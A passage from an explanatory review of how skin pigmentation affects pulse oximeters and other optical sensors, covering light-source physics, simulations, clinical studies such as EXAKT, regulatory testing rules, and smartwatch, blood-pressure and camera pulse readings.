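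Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, tested this with a nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs shorter wavelengths more. The polish shifted the centre of a red LED's spectrum by about 7 nanometres. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and placed a glass slide coated with the polish in the light path. An LED oximeter then read too high, with larger errors at lower saturations. The readings from a laser oximeter, whose red light spans less than one nanometre, did not change.

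They also tested nine volunteers with light skin and nine with dark skin. Average bias was higher in the dark-skinned group by 2.2 points on one LED device and 0.8 on another, but by only 0.3 on the lasers. Four of the five authors worked for the company developing the laser oximeter. The sensors were also on different fingers and in slightly different positions, so the light source may not explain the whole difference. *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement* (Blaney and Fantini, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Bierman and colleagues on 31 people that also supports the light-source explanation. $R$ depended on whether the source had a broad or narrow linewidth, and more strongly in people with more melanin.

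The cancellation also fails when some light reaches the detector without passing through pulsing blood, because that light adds to DC but not to AC. Suppose 20 millivolts of each colour leaks straight from lamp to detector in the example above. In light skin, $R$ stays at 0.65 because the leak adds equally to both colours. Suppose darker skin then blocks 89% more of the red light and 51% more of the infrared. The red signal becomes a pulse of 1.43 millivolts on a steady level of 240, and the infrared becomes a pulse of 9.8 on 1,000. $R$ drops to 0.61, which raises the reading by a point. When Narayana Swamy and colleagues removed the barrier that blocked such leaks in their bench test, the oximeter read too high. A poorly fitting finger clip might cause the same problem.

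Light that bounces back from shallow skin has a similar effect. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) placed reflective sensors on neighbouring dark and light patches of skin on two pigs and lowered the animals' blood oxygen to about 70%. The red AC/DC ratio changed less on dark skin, while the infrared ratio was largely unaffected. Because the patches were on the same animal, differences in illness or blood oxygen can't explain the result. But the sensors used LEDs, which emit a range of wavelengths, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that range from the effect of shallow reflection.

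A weak signal alone is a less convincing explanation for readings that are consistently too high, because grey filters that dimmed both colours equally did not raise the readings in the bench tests. Weak light is more likely to increase scatter in the readings or prevent a reading. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, suggest that scatter also arises because melanin lies in small clumps, so a slight movement of the sensor changes how much melanin the light crosses.

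Low blood flow shrinks the AC signal and may make the other problems worse. Pologe and colleagues describe a study of 146 healthy volunteers in which readings were too high more often in people with darker skin, and low flow appeared to add to the error. The study shows that skin pigment and low flow interact in people, but it does not establish the mechanism.

The mix of skin tones among calibration volunteers determines how the error is divided between groups. Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of these volunteers are usually light-skinned. If dark skin lowers $R$ by 0.04 at a given saturation, an oximeter calibrated on that mix reads 0.15 points too low in light skin and 0.85 points too high in dark skin. With equal numbers in each group, the errors become −0.5 and +0.5, but the one-point gap remains because one curve cannot fit both groups. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers,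 as the FDA's draft guidance proposes, would make the gap easier to detect and divide the error more evenly, but would not remove the cause of the gap.

### Simulated light paths

Monte Carlo simulations trace the paths of millions of light particles through model tissue, with chance deciding where each one scatters. Researchers can change the melanin while holding everything else constant, which is impossible in people. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2024) modelled light passing through a finger at oxygen saturations of 70 to 100%. *Exploring the bias* (Narayana Swamy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared transmitted and reflected light, tracing 50 million particles per run. Blaney and Fantini combined Monte Carlo path lengths with a simpler model of the deeper tissue to compare lasers with LEDs.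 *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models evaluated through reflective pulsatile Monte Carlo* (Chan, Rathod and Franklin, 2025) modelled reflected light in six layers of skin, with 100 million particles per run.

| Simulation | Light path | Melanin (share of epidermis) | Effect of more melanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Halawani and colleagues | Through a 13 mm finger | 2.55%, 15.5%, 30.5% | Average bias rises from 1.7 to 9.3 points |
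| Narayana Swamy and colleagues | Through a 4.1 mm finger | 5%, 25% | No measurable change |
| Narayana Swamy and colleagues | Reflected, lamp and detector together | 5%, 25% | $R$ falls from about 0.36 to 0.28 at 90% saturation |
| Narayana Swamy and colleagues | Reflected, 4.5 mm apart | 5%, 25% | No measurable change |
| Blaney and Fantini | Through a slab, lasers | Up to 43% | None |
| Blaney and Fantini | Through a slab, 50 nm LEDs | Up to 43% | Reads too high, especially at low saturation |
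| Chan and colleagues | Reflected, 0.13 mm apart | 1% to 43% | Error of up to 46.67% |

Two of the three models show no effect of melanin when single-wavelength light passes right through the finger. The third, by Al-Halawani and colleagues, does show an effect, but there are reasons to doubt its size. Their simulated heartbeat doubles the blood in veins as well as arteries. The output is noisy, with the infrared AC/DC in medium skin jumping from 0.22 to 0.36 between saturations of 85% and 90%. Their bias of 9.3 points is nearly three times the hospital figure they compare it with, and their published equations give about 10.3. They cite as support the ratio of dark-skin to light-skin bias, which is 5.5 in the simulation and 6.6 in the hospital data. This support is weak because the hospital bias in light skin is only half a point, so a small change in it would alter the ratio greatly.

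Readings from reflected light are more vulnerable to skin pigment than readings from transmitted light. In a model by Narayana Swamy and colleagues, darker skin cut the red AC by 86% but the red DC by only 81% when the lamp and detector were together, because some light returned without reaching an artery. Moving them apart forced the detected light to travel deeper, and the difference faded. This mechanism probably can't account for most of the errors seen in hospitals, where oximeters usually send light through the finger. Broad light sources can affect both designs.

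Chan and colleagues also used their simulation to test a correction. They first fitted a standard curve to the lightest skin, which produced the maximum error of 46.67% when they applied it to the rest. They then compared 25 formulas that included the melanin fraction $m$ and chose

$$\text{SpO2} = 1.1026 - (0.2795 + 5.4755\,m^2)R - 0.0462R^2,$$

where SpO2 is a fraction rather than a percentage. For $R = 0.65$, the formula gives 90% when melanin fills 1% of the epidermis and 76% when it fills 20%. It reduced the maximum error to 3.21%.

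The formula fits the simulated data well, but Chan and colleagues tested it on the same data they used to fit it, and not on patients. Their lamp and detector were also only 0.13 millimetres apart, which exaggerates the effect of melanin, so the coefficients would not suit an ordinary oximeter. The correction also needs a melanin estimate within 5% of the true value. If the true fraction is 20% and the device uses 21%, the reading in the example falls by 1.5 points. Current skin-tone measurements can differ greatly between two sides of one finger, so this accuracy will be hard to achieve.

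Lasers would avoid this extra measurement. Blaney and Fantini prefer them for that reason, while noting that they would not cure a weak signal.

### Heart rate and the colour of the light

A heart-rate estimate needs only the timing of the beats. Pulses 0.8 seconds apart mean 75 beats per minute whether each pulse measures 13 millivolts or 12.2, although that difference changes an oxygen reading by one percentage point. Melanin does not change when the peaks occur, so it shouldn't make heart rate consistently too high or too low. But it can weaken the signal until noise or movement hides some beats, which is likely to cause an occasional large error or a missing reading.

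Most watches measure heart rate with green light, which blood absorbs strongly, so the pulse stands out better against the steady background. Melanin, which darkens skin, also absorbs green light. By the formula Blaney and Fantini use, it absorbs green at 530 nanometres about twice as strongly as red at 660 and seven times as strongly as infrared at 940. The review *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy* describes an experiment by Fallow and colleagues in which green still gave the clearest signal at rest across all skin types, and green or blue did so during movement.

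Wrist sensors must use reflected light, and tissue differences other than pigment also affect the reading. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations by Ajmal and colleagues in which the AC/DC ratio fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest Fitzpatrick types, but by more than 60% between people of normal weight and people with severe obesity. Skin thickness, blood flow and the depth of the arteries change with body weight. A study of wrist readings that compares skin tones without recording body weight could therefore mistake an effect of body weight for an effect of skin tone.

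## Pulse oximeters and missed low oxygen in darker skin

Doctors and nurses use oximeter readings to decide who needs oxygen, who should move to intensive care and who can go home, so a falsely high reading can delay care. Researchers suspected decades ago that these high readings are more common in people with dark skin. Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, describe a 1990 intensive-care study that found larger errors in Black patients than in White ones. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* credits Bickler and colleagues with showing in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy dark-skinned volunteers. The same group later found that the error was largest at saturations below 80%. Concern then faded as the technology improved.

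### The 2020 comparison of Black and White patients

A letter by Sjoding and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* renewed concern in 2020. They searched two sets of hospital records for oximeter readings taken within ten minutes of an arterial blood sample. One set came from 1,609 patients who received extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital from January through July 2020, and the other from 8,392 intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

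Sjoding and colleagues counted how many oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, which staff would usually accept, came with an arterial saturation below 88%. This is occult hypoxaemia, low oxygen that the oximeter doesn't reveal. At Michigan, it occurred with 88 of 749 such readings in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in White patients (3.6%). In the larger set, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting for age, sex and a score for the severity of circulatory failure hardly changed the Michigan rates (11.4% and 3.6%).

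The records listed race but not skin tone. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* also objects that the letter pooled oximeters from several manufacturers, so it can't show which devices caused the errors. A patient's oxygen level can change in ten minutes, which adds error in both groups.

The share of acceptable readings that come from people with low oxygen depends partly on how common low oxygen is. In the earlier example, 5% of group B had low oxygen and this share was 1.5%. If 10% had low oxygen, the same oximeter would give a share of 3.1%. A higher rate of low oxygen among Black patients could therefore explain part of a threefold gap between Black and White patients. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the AUROC for detecting an arterial saturation below 88% was also lower in Black patients at Michigan (0.84 against 0.89), and AUROC does not depend on how common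 a condition is. A constant upward shift in readings would have left AUROC unchanged, so the lower value suggests that readings in Black patients were also more scattered, or that the error grew as oxygen fell. A different mix of mild and severe cases could also have lowered the AUROC.

The gap also appears outside intensive care, on ordinary wards. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* covers more than 30,000 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration and reports more occult hypoxaemia, greater bias and worse precision in Black patients. If an oximeter always read two points too high in a given patient, staff could take one blood sample and subtract two from every later reading. Worse precision means the error varies more, so this correction is less reliable. In this study, a blood sample that agreed well with the oximeter gave some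 reassurance about later normal readings in White patients, but less in Black patients.

### Delayed treatment

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals used an oxygen saturation below 94% as a criterion for giving remdesivir and dexamethasone, so an oximeter that read too high could hide a patient's eligibility. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, using 213,229 pairs of measurements from 24,504 patients at 186 hospitals. After adjustment for factors including age, illness and blood chemistry, oximeters read 0.93 points higher relative to arterial blood in Black patients than in White patients, and 0.49 points higher in Hispanic patients than in White patients.

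Among 8,635 patients whose oximeter read at least 94% on admission without extra oxygen, the odds of an unrecognised need for treatment were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients. An unrecognised need meant that the first arterial measurement was below 94% while the oximeter showed 94% or more. These patients received treatment after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose oximeter also read low.

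The delay of about 48 minutes is an average over patients of all races. The medians were 9.5 and 7.4 hours among Black patients and 7.1 and 7.2 hours among White patients, but this difference between the races was not statistically significant. The comparison may also overstate the effect of the oximeter, because patients with two low readings were probably sicker than patients with one, and doctors treat sicker patients sooner. The analysis adjusted for age, weight and other illnesses but not for arterial saturation. On the other hand, everyone in the study had an arterial blood sample, which reveals the oximeter's error. A patient with a falsely reassuring reading and no blood sample would have waited longer and would not appear in the data.

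Evidence on patient outcomes is mixed. Patients with an unrecognised need had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days (95% interval 1.4 to 4.2). Their odds of dying in hospital were, if anything, lower (odds ratio 0.84, 95% interval 0.71 to 1.01), which fits the suspicion that the comparison group was sicker.

*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* compares how ill 748 COVID-19 patients at a large teaching hospital were when staff moved them to intensive care. Oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but median arterial saturations were 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in patients of Black or mixed ethnicity and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. The average breathing rate, whose measurement doesn't depend on skin tone, was 26 breaths a minute in White patients and 30 to 31 in the other two groups. We would expect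 these differences if staff waited for the same oximeter reading before moving patients and some patients had to become sicker to reach it. But the study didn't observe the decisions, and differences in how late patients came to hospital could also explain some of the pattern.

The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found too little evidence for a firm conclusion about unequal clinical consequences. Most studies show that occult hypoxaemia is more common in one group and, separately, that patients who have it do worse. Few trace a wrong reading through a delayed decision to a worse outcome.

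### Measured skin tone and five home oximeters

The largest study to measure skin tone with a colour meter is EXAKT, which Martin and colleagues published in January 2026. It grew out of a pandemic scheme in which the National Health Service (NHS) in England gave people fingertip oximeters to use at home. The NHS told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less, so an oximeter that read too high could keep someone at home who needed medical help.

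Martin and colleagues tested the devices against arterial blood, so they needed patients who already had a tube in an artery. They recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive-care units between June 2022 and August 2024, deliberately including more people with dark skin than such units usually treat. Staff put two of the five oximeter models on fingers of the same hand, recorded the readings once they settled, and immediately took a routine blood sample. This avoids the ten-minute gap in studies based on hospital records. The 5,656 blood samples gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. The researchers calculated each patient's individual typology angle (ITA) from four colour-meter readings on the back of the hand, and 150 patients fell in the darkest band.

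All five oximeter models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, whatever the patient's skin color. At the same arterial saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher, depending on the model, for a patient with typical dark skin (an ITA of −44°) than for one with typical light skin (46°). This made readings in dark skin more accurate at high saturations, where it offset the tendency to read too low, and less accurate at low saturations. ARMS therefore showed no consistent pattern with skin color, and most of it came from random scatter.

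The effect on missed cases was much larger. Martin and colleagues took the samples with an arterial saturation of 92% or less and calculated how often the oximeter showed more than 94%, a reading at which a person at home would not have been told to call anyone. Across oximeter models, the rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% in light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% in dark skin. For each model, the rate was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher in dark skin, or 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. False alarms became less common as skin got darker.

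A shift of about one point can do this because most of the low samples were only slightly low. Of the 891 samples at 92% or less, 796 were between 88% and 92%, where a small error is enough to push a reading over the threshold. The figures therefore mostly describe mild hypoxaemia. Oximeter readings above 92% when the true saturation was below 88% also tended to be more common with darker skin, but only 95 samples were below 88%, so the estimates were imprecise.

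The choice of oximeter model mattered as much as skin tone. The model with the highest miss rate missed 26.9% of low-oxygen cases in light skin, while another missed only 7.6% in dark skin. Models that missed few cases tended to read too low and gave more false alarms, so the second model isn't necessarily better overall. It might still be the right one to buy for a scheme in which a false alarm leads only to a phone call.

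EXAKT tested cheap fingertip oximeters, so its figures don't apply to hospital bedside monitors. Its patients were also critically ill, and poor blood flow to the fingers can worsen the effect of pigment. The same oximeters may have smaller errors when people use them at home.

The rates in these studies look very different, partly because the studies use different denominators. Sjoding and colleagues divided the number of acceptable readings with low arterial saturation by the number of all acceptable readings. Martin and colleagues divided by the number of low arterial saturations instead. Fawzy and colleagues used the same definition of occult hypoxaemia as Sjoding and colleagues but divided by all pairs of measurements.

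| Study | What it counted | Out of | Black patients or dark skin | White patients or light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues, Michigan | SaO2 below 88% | Readings of 92–96% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Sjoding and colleagues, 178 hospitals | SaO2 below 88% | Readings of 92–96% | 17.0% | 6.2% |
| Fawzy and colleagues | SaO2 below 88% with a reading of 92–96% | All pairs | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Martin and colleagues | Readings above 94% | SaO2 of 92% or less | 7.6–62.2% | 1.2–26.9% |

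The ranking of groups by occult hypoxaemia can depend on whether a study counts patients or measurements. In the data of Fawzy and colleagues, 20.9% of Hispanic patients had occult hypoxaemia at least once, compared with 18.3% of Black patients, although the average error was smaller in Hispanic patients. Hispanic patients also had more blood samples each (about ten, compared with eight), which gave the hospital more chances to find an episode. The two groups had almost the same rate per measurement.

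### Studies that found little or no effect

Nine of the 18 prospective clinical studies in the review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine, *A multicentre prospective observational study comparing arterial blood gas values* (Pilcher, Ploen and colleagues, 2020), included 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand. Just one of them had dark skin (Fitzpatrick type V or VI), so the study could compare only light and medium skin. Another of the nine, with 295 adults in an American emergency department, found equal bias and precision across skin tones, but also found that the oximeter worked poorly more often in people with darker skin. Average error doesn't capture an oximeter's failure to settle on a reading.

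A study of 394 intensive-care patients by Ebmeier and colleagues (2018) found that skin tone affected pulse oximeter readings. Martin and colleagues cite it as evidence of greater bias in darker skin, while Marlar and colleagues describe the difference as measurable but not clinically significant.

Marlar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own data, which are useful because they record both race and graded skin colour. The 579 patients had taken part in earlier trials that the oximeter manufacturer Masimo sponsored at a Californian hospital. Research staff had matched each patient's skin to one of ten drawings of hands in different shades. Self-described Black patients ranged from shade 1 to 9 and self-described White patients from 1 to 6, so the two groups overlapped across more than half the scale. Marlar and colleagues found statistically significant differences in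 error between some shades, but no clinically significant association.

Their averages nevertheless move in the same direction as EXAKT's. The oximeter read 0.53 points too low in the lightest shade. The error changed with each step up to shade 6, where the oximeter read 0.39 points too high, a total shift of 0.92 points. The pattern does not hold in the three shades beyond that, but they contain only 11 patients. By race, the readings averaged 0.55 points too high in Black patients and 0.17 too low in White patients, a gap of 0.72. Marlar and colleagues dismiss such differences because they fall within the monitor's expected accuracy. That is a weak reason, since the accuracy figure describes the scatter of single readings, and EXAKT found large differences in missed cases from shifts of this size. Their data couldn't show whether the same was true of this monitor, because only 20 of the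 4,030 pairs were cases of occult hypoxaemia.

Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no evidence that skin tone affected oximeter readings in 100 Brazilian patients, although they measured skin tone with a colour meter. They estimated that two of the three oximeters read about 2 points higher at an ITA of −50° (darker skin) than at 50°, measured on the back of the hand, with 95% intervals from roughly 1 point lower to 5 points higher. On the third oximeter, the estimate was close to zero. These results do not contradict EXAKT, because all three intervals include both no effect and an effect of 1.5 points, the largest in EXAKT. With 100 patients and one measurement per patient on each device, the study was too small to distinguish between the two.

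Most of the disagreement is about how much a shift of about one point matters. Fawzy and colleagues put the difference between Black and White patients at 0.93 points, Marlar and colleagues' data give 0.72, and EXAKT gives 0.6 to 1.5 for measured skin tone. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a meta-analysis, pooled eight studies and found that oximeters read 1.11 points too high on average in people with dark skin. These studies differ in their patients, devices and methods, so the similarity of their results is probably not a coincidence.

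### Why the size of the gap varies

Device design is clearly one reason the bias varies. In the meta-analysis, nearly all the variation in bias beyond chance was within studies rather than between them, as one would expect if a single study tested several oximeters or several oxygen levels. Martin and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Leeb and colleagues in which 9 of 11 fingertip oximeters, but not the other two, performed worse in the volunteers with the darkest skin. Pooled hospital records average over these differences between devices, and few of the records list the oximeter model.

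The range of oxygen levels also matters, because a study of mostly well-oxygenated patients will find little error if the error grows as oxygen falls. The average arterial saturation in Marlar and colleagues' data was 96.3%, and Barros and colleagues had nobody below 85%. By contrast, *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* quotes Crooks and colleagues' study of COVID-19 patients with arterial saturations of 85% to 89%. Their readings were too high by 2.4 points in White patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 5.8 in Asian patients. Pigment alone would not predict a larger error in Asian patients than in Black patients, so something else must have differed between these groups, such as how ill they were.

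Poor blood flow is a plausible explanation. It makes readings less reliable in everyone and seems to add to the effect of pigment. Studies handle it differently, which affects what they can find. Barros and colleagues excluded patients with poor blood flow to the fingers, in whom pigment may matter most. Martin and colleagues included them but couldn't separate the effect of blood flow from that of pigment. Sjoding and colleagues adjusted for failing circulation and found almost the same gap, but their score covers the whole body and may be a poor measure of blood flow to the finger.

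Barros and colleagues suggest another explanation for the findings from hospital records. If poorer hospitals have sicker patients, worse equipment and more patients from minority groups, then pooling data across hospitals will create a racial gap even if skin color has no effect. This could have happened in the 178-hospital comparison. It can't explain the gap at Michigan, where all the patients were in one hospital, and the EXAKT analysis adjusted for differences between its 24 sites.

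Poor measurement of skin tone usually makes a real effect look smaller. In the Brazilian study, 79 of the 100 patients described themselves as White, but the colour meter put 65 in the brown or dark bands, so race would have been a nearly useless proxy for skin tone. The measurement site also mattered. Barros and colleagues measured both the back of the hand and the pad of the finger that held the oximeter, and the angles from the two sites were only weakly correlated (0.23). When they used the finger pad, the estimated effect of darker skin changed direction on two of the three oximeters, though the intervals again included zero. EXAKT measured only the back of the hand. If skin tone there poorly reflects the pigment in the light's path, the true effect could be larger than EXAKT found.

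### Breathing pauses during sleep

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly during sleep. A common rule for scoring overnight sleep studies counts such an event only if the oximeter's oxygen reading falls by at least 4 points. In November 2026 Azarbarzin and colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* that this rule seems to miss events in Black patients. Among events visible in the airflow signal, the proportion that met the rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one large American cohort and 20% lower in another, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

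The EXAKT results don't predict this directly, because a constant error would cancel out. If an oximeter always reads one point too high, a fall from 96% to 92% appears as 97% to 93%, which is still 4 points. The oximeter misses the event only if its error grows as oxygen falls. If it is correct at 96% but reads half a point too high at 92%, it records a fall of 3.5 points, and the event doesn't count. Broad-spectrum light sources should cause this kind of error in dark skin.

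Azarbarzin and colleagues also scored severity by how strongly the heart rate responded to each event, and this measure showed no comparable racial difference. It was associated with later heart disease or death in Black participants in both cohorts, whereas the oxygen-based measures were not significantly associated with either. This makes it less likely that the events were milder in Black participants. But the study compared participants by race rather than skin tone, and it had no arterial blood measurements to show how far oxygen actually fell. Body weight, lung volume and the length of each breathing pause also affect how far oxygen falls, so the oximeter may not explain the whole difference.

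Azarbarzin argues for more accurate measurement rather than a separate threshold for each race. Skin tone varies widely within a racial group, so a separate threshold would be wrong for many of the people it was meant to help.

### What approved oximeters have to show

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for pulse oximeters requires observations from only ten people and does not specify their skin tone. Its only measure of accuracy is ARMS. A revision is under way. The UK medicines regulator does not approve devices directly. It expects manufacturers to meet the ISO standard but doesn't oblige them to.

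The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for slightly more since 2013. According to Marlar and colleagues' summary of its guidance, a manufacturer should lower the blood oxygen of at least ten healthy volunteers and collect at least 200 pairs of measurements. At least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that is more, should have dark skin. The agency expects an ARMS of at most 2 to 3 points over saturations from 70% to 100%.

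A device can pass this test with a very large gap. Suppose an oximeter is correct on average in eight light-skinned volunteers and reads 5 points too high in two dark-skinned ones, with a scatter of 1.5 points in both groups and the same number of readings from each person. Then

$$\text{ARMS} = \sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.2 \times 5^2} = 2.7,$$

which is inside the limit. Recruiting only dark-skinned volunteers would not solve the problem either. The pooled results for dark skin in the meta-analysis, a bias of 1.11 points and a scatter of 1.52, give an ARMS of 1.88, comfortably within the limit for an oximeter that reads too high by more than a point.

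Healthy volunteers in a laboratory are also easier to measure than patients. All three oximeters in the Brazilian study had regulatory approval, but in intensive care two had an ARMS above 3 points (3.36 and 3.61) and the third was just below (2.91).

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends a new minimum of 150 participants with 20 to 24 pairs of measurements each, for a total of at least 3,000 pairs, and adds limits on how much bias may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues welcome this but consider the 1.5-point limit too generous. It applies across a 100° range of ITA, slightly wider than the 90° between the typical dark and light skin in EXAKT. The worst of the five home oximeters, with a difference of 1.5 points over 90°, might just fail. An oximeter with a difference of 1.2 points would probably pass, yet the EXAKT results suggest that it could still miss far more cases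 of low oxygen in dark skin than in light.

A stricter limit on the permitted difference would require manufacturers to test more people to show that a device meets it, and the Brazilian study could establish little with 100 patients. Another option is to require that an oximeter detect some minimum share of low saturations in every skin-tone group. This would test for missed cases directly, but it would need many more measurements near the thresholds that doctors and patients use.

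The draft is still not final, so the 2013 recommendations remained the agency's final guidance for oximeters cleared in 2026. A manufacturer could still follow them by testing ten healthy volunteers, two of them with dark skin, with no separate limit on the difference in accuracy between those two and the other eight.

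## Heart rate, blood pressure and camera readings across skin tones

The errors of pulse oximeters don't show whether other optical readings are less accurate in darker skin, because heart rate depends on the timing of the pulse, blood-pressure estimates depend largely on its shape, and cameras work with a much weaker signal than a sensor on the skin. Researchers have tested these readings less thoroughly than pulse oximeters, and few of their studies include many people with the darkest skin.

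### Heart rate from a watch

Researchers have not settled whether watches measure heart rate less accurately in darker skin. Any gap in accuracy during steady exercise is probably small for people with light to brown skin, but there is little evidence on people with the darkest skin.

The meta-analysis *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* (Singh, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) found only four studies of pulse rate from wearables by skin pigmentation, with 140,771 pairs of measurements from just 176 people. Early results conflict. Shcherbina and colleagues (2017) linked darker skin and higher body weight to larger errors, while Bent and colleagues (2020), who studied equal numbers of people at each skin tone, found no significant difference.

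In January 2026 Kostrna and colleagues reported a test of four watches on 58 Hispanic adults with an average age of 23. Thirty had Fitzpatrick type III skin, 24 had type IV and four had type V. They sat still for five minutes, pedalled a recumbent bicycle for ten minutes at alternating moderate and vigorous effort, and rested again. The researchers compared the watches with a chest strap that records the heart's electrical signal. The mean absolute error was 2.5 beats per minute for the Apple Watch, 2.9 for the Garmin, 3.4 for the Samsung and 3.9 for the Fitbit.

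With all four watches pooled, percentage errors were larger in type V skin than in types III and IV. A randomly chosen type V result had a larger error than a randomly chosen type III result about three times in four. But the 11 type V results came from at most four people, and the statistical test treated each watch as a separate person. When Kostrna and colleagues analysed the watches one at a time, the only significant difference between skin types was in the average direction of the Samsung's error, and that finding was based on two people with type V skin.

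Body weight had a clearer effect on the direction of the error. Within each skin type, the watches' readings relative to the chest strap were 1.2 to 1.8 beats per minute higher in people with a body mass index (BMI) above 30 than in those with a BMI below 25. Between skin types III and IV in the same weight group, the difference was only about 0.2 beats per minute. The study's abstract links higher BMI to larger percentage errors, but the results show no such difference between the two weight groups (p = 0.88).

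Participants held the bicycle's handles throughout, which largely removed movement as a cause of error, so the experiment can't show whether movement causes larger errors in darker skin. Exercise intensity did vary, and errors fell as heart rate rose. Part of the fall in percentage error is arithmetic, since an error of three beats per minute is 5% of a heart rate of 60 but 2% of a heart rate of 150. Hung and colleagues (2025), however, found larger errors at higher intensity on recumbent bicycles. In people with more body fat and darker skin, the Garmin watch's errors shrank at higher intensity, while the Samsung's grew.

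All these factors together explained only 1% to 11% of the variation in error, depending on the watch and the measure. Adding the wearer's identity raised this to between 7% and 26%, so error also depends on differences between people that the study didn't measure, such as how the watch fits.

A comparison of visible and infrared light gives some support to the idea that skin pigment affects heart-rate accuracy. Adewumi and Oladunni (2026), in *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography*, analysed pulse recordings that Appel and Theart had made from 108 people using both kinds of light. With visible light, the average error was 5.4 beats per minute in the 24 people with the four darkest Monk shades, which implies about 4.1 in the other 84. With infrared light, which melanin absorbs less, the errors were 5.2 and 5.0. The gap is smaller with infrared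 light, as expected if pigment affects accuracy, but 24 people are too few to establish the size of the gap.

*Investigating the Design of a Photoplethysmography Device for Vital Sign Monitoring* found slightly better signal quality in darker skin, a result that surprised its authors and that they call debatable. They judged the red signal by comparing it with the infrared one, so the method could miss a problem that affected both.

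### Blood pressure from a sensor on the skin

Fairness is one reason people want to measure blood pressure without a cuff. *Disparities in Blood Pressure Measurement*, a 2026 review, notes that cuffless devices could help people with very large arms, whom ordinary cuffs often don't fit, and people who live far from a clinic. It is not yet clear whether optical estimates of blood pressure work equally well across skin tones. Their errors are large enough in everyone that a moderate gap is hard to detect.

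*Does Skin Tone Affect Machine Learning Classification Accuracy Applied to Photoplethysmography Signals?* (Aston, 2024) describes the most direct experiment. It used the Aurora BP dataset, which contains PPG recordings of about 15 seconds, blood-pressure readings and Fitzpatrick skin types for 823 people, of whom 311 had type I skin and only eight had type VI. Aston described the shape and regularity of each pulse recording with 100 numbers, and trained a classifier on people with type I skin to recognise a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg or more. The classifier was right 68.4% of the time for other people with type I skin. Its accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower for type II and 23.1 points lower, at 45.3%, for type VI.

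These figures exaggerate the effect of skin tone. The type I recordings were half high and half normal, but recordings from the other types were mostly normal, and the classifier was usually worse at recognising normal readings. A classifier that correctly identifies 80% of high readings and 40% of normal ones is right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but only 48% of the time if one recording in five is high. Aston had also tuned the classifier to perform as well as possible on type I skin. The drop from type I to type II, which are both light, suggests that something other than pigment contributed.

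The kinds of error did differ by skin type, however. In types IV and VI the classifier correctly identified more than 80% of high readings but fewer than half of normal ones, compared with 69% and 68% in type I. The main problem for types IV and VI would therefore be false alarms. In type V it identified only 44% of high readings, and Aston found no explanation.

Aston then trained a second classifier on all six skin types. Accuracy rose by 13.8 points in type VI and fell slightly in type V. This second experiment also used equal numbers of high and normal recordings for every skin type, which alone would have raised the scores of a classifier that was better at recognising high readings. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the more varied training data helped, though training on a wide range of skin tones is still sensible.

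Adewumi and Oladunni used a different method on the same dataset and found no obvious accuracy gap between skin types. Their model started from three cuff readings per person and predicted how blood pressure would change afterwards. In one version, the average systolic error was 7.5 mmHg for skin types I and II, 7.7 for types III and IV, and 7.6 for types V and VI. Only 25 of the 653 people had skin types V or VI.

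The similar errors are also little evidence that the optical signal (PPG) works equally well across skin tones, because the model hardly used it. In a matched comparison, a model with the cuff readings, the elapsed time and the person's posture and activity had an average error of 7.9 mmHg, and adding PPG lowered this by 0.2 mmHg. Errors in people with dark skin would therefore have been much the same even if PPG had been useless for them.

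### Pulse from a video of the face

Remote PPG measures the pulse with an ordinary camera, without touching the skin. Each heartbeat changes how much light the facial skin absorbs, which alters its colour too slightly for the eye to see. Software finds the face in each frame, picks out the skin and averages its red, green and blue values over thousands of pixels. At 25 frames per second, this gives 25 values per second for each colour. The green signal usually carries the clearest pulse.

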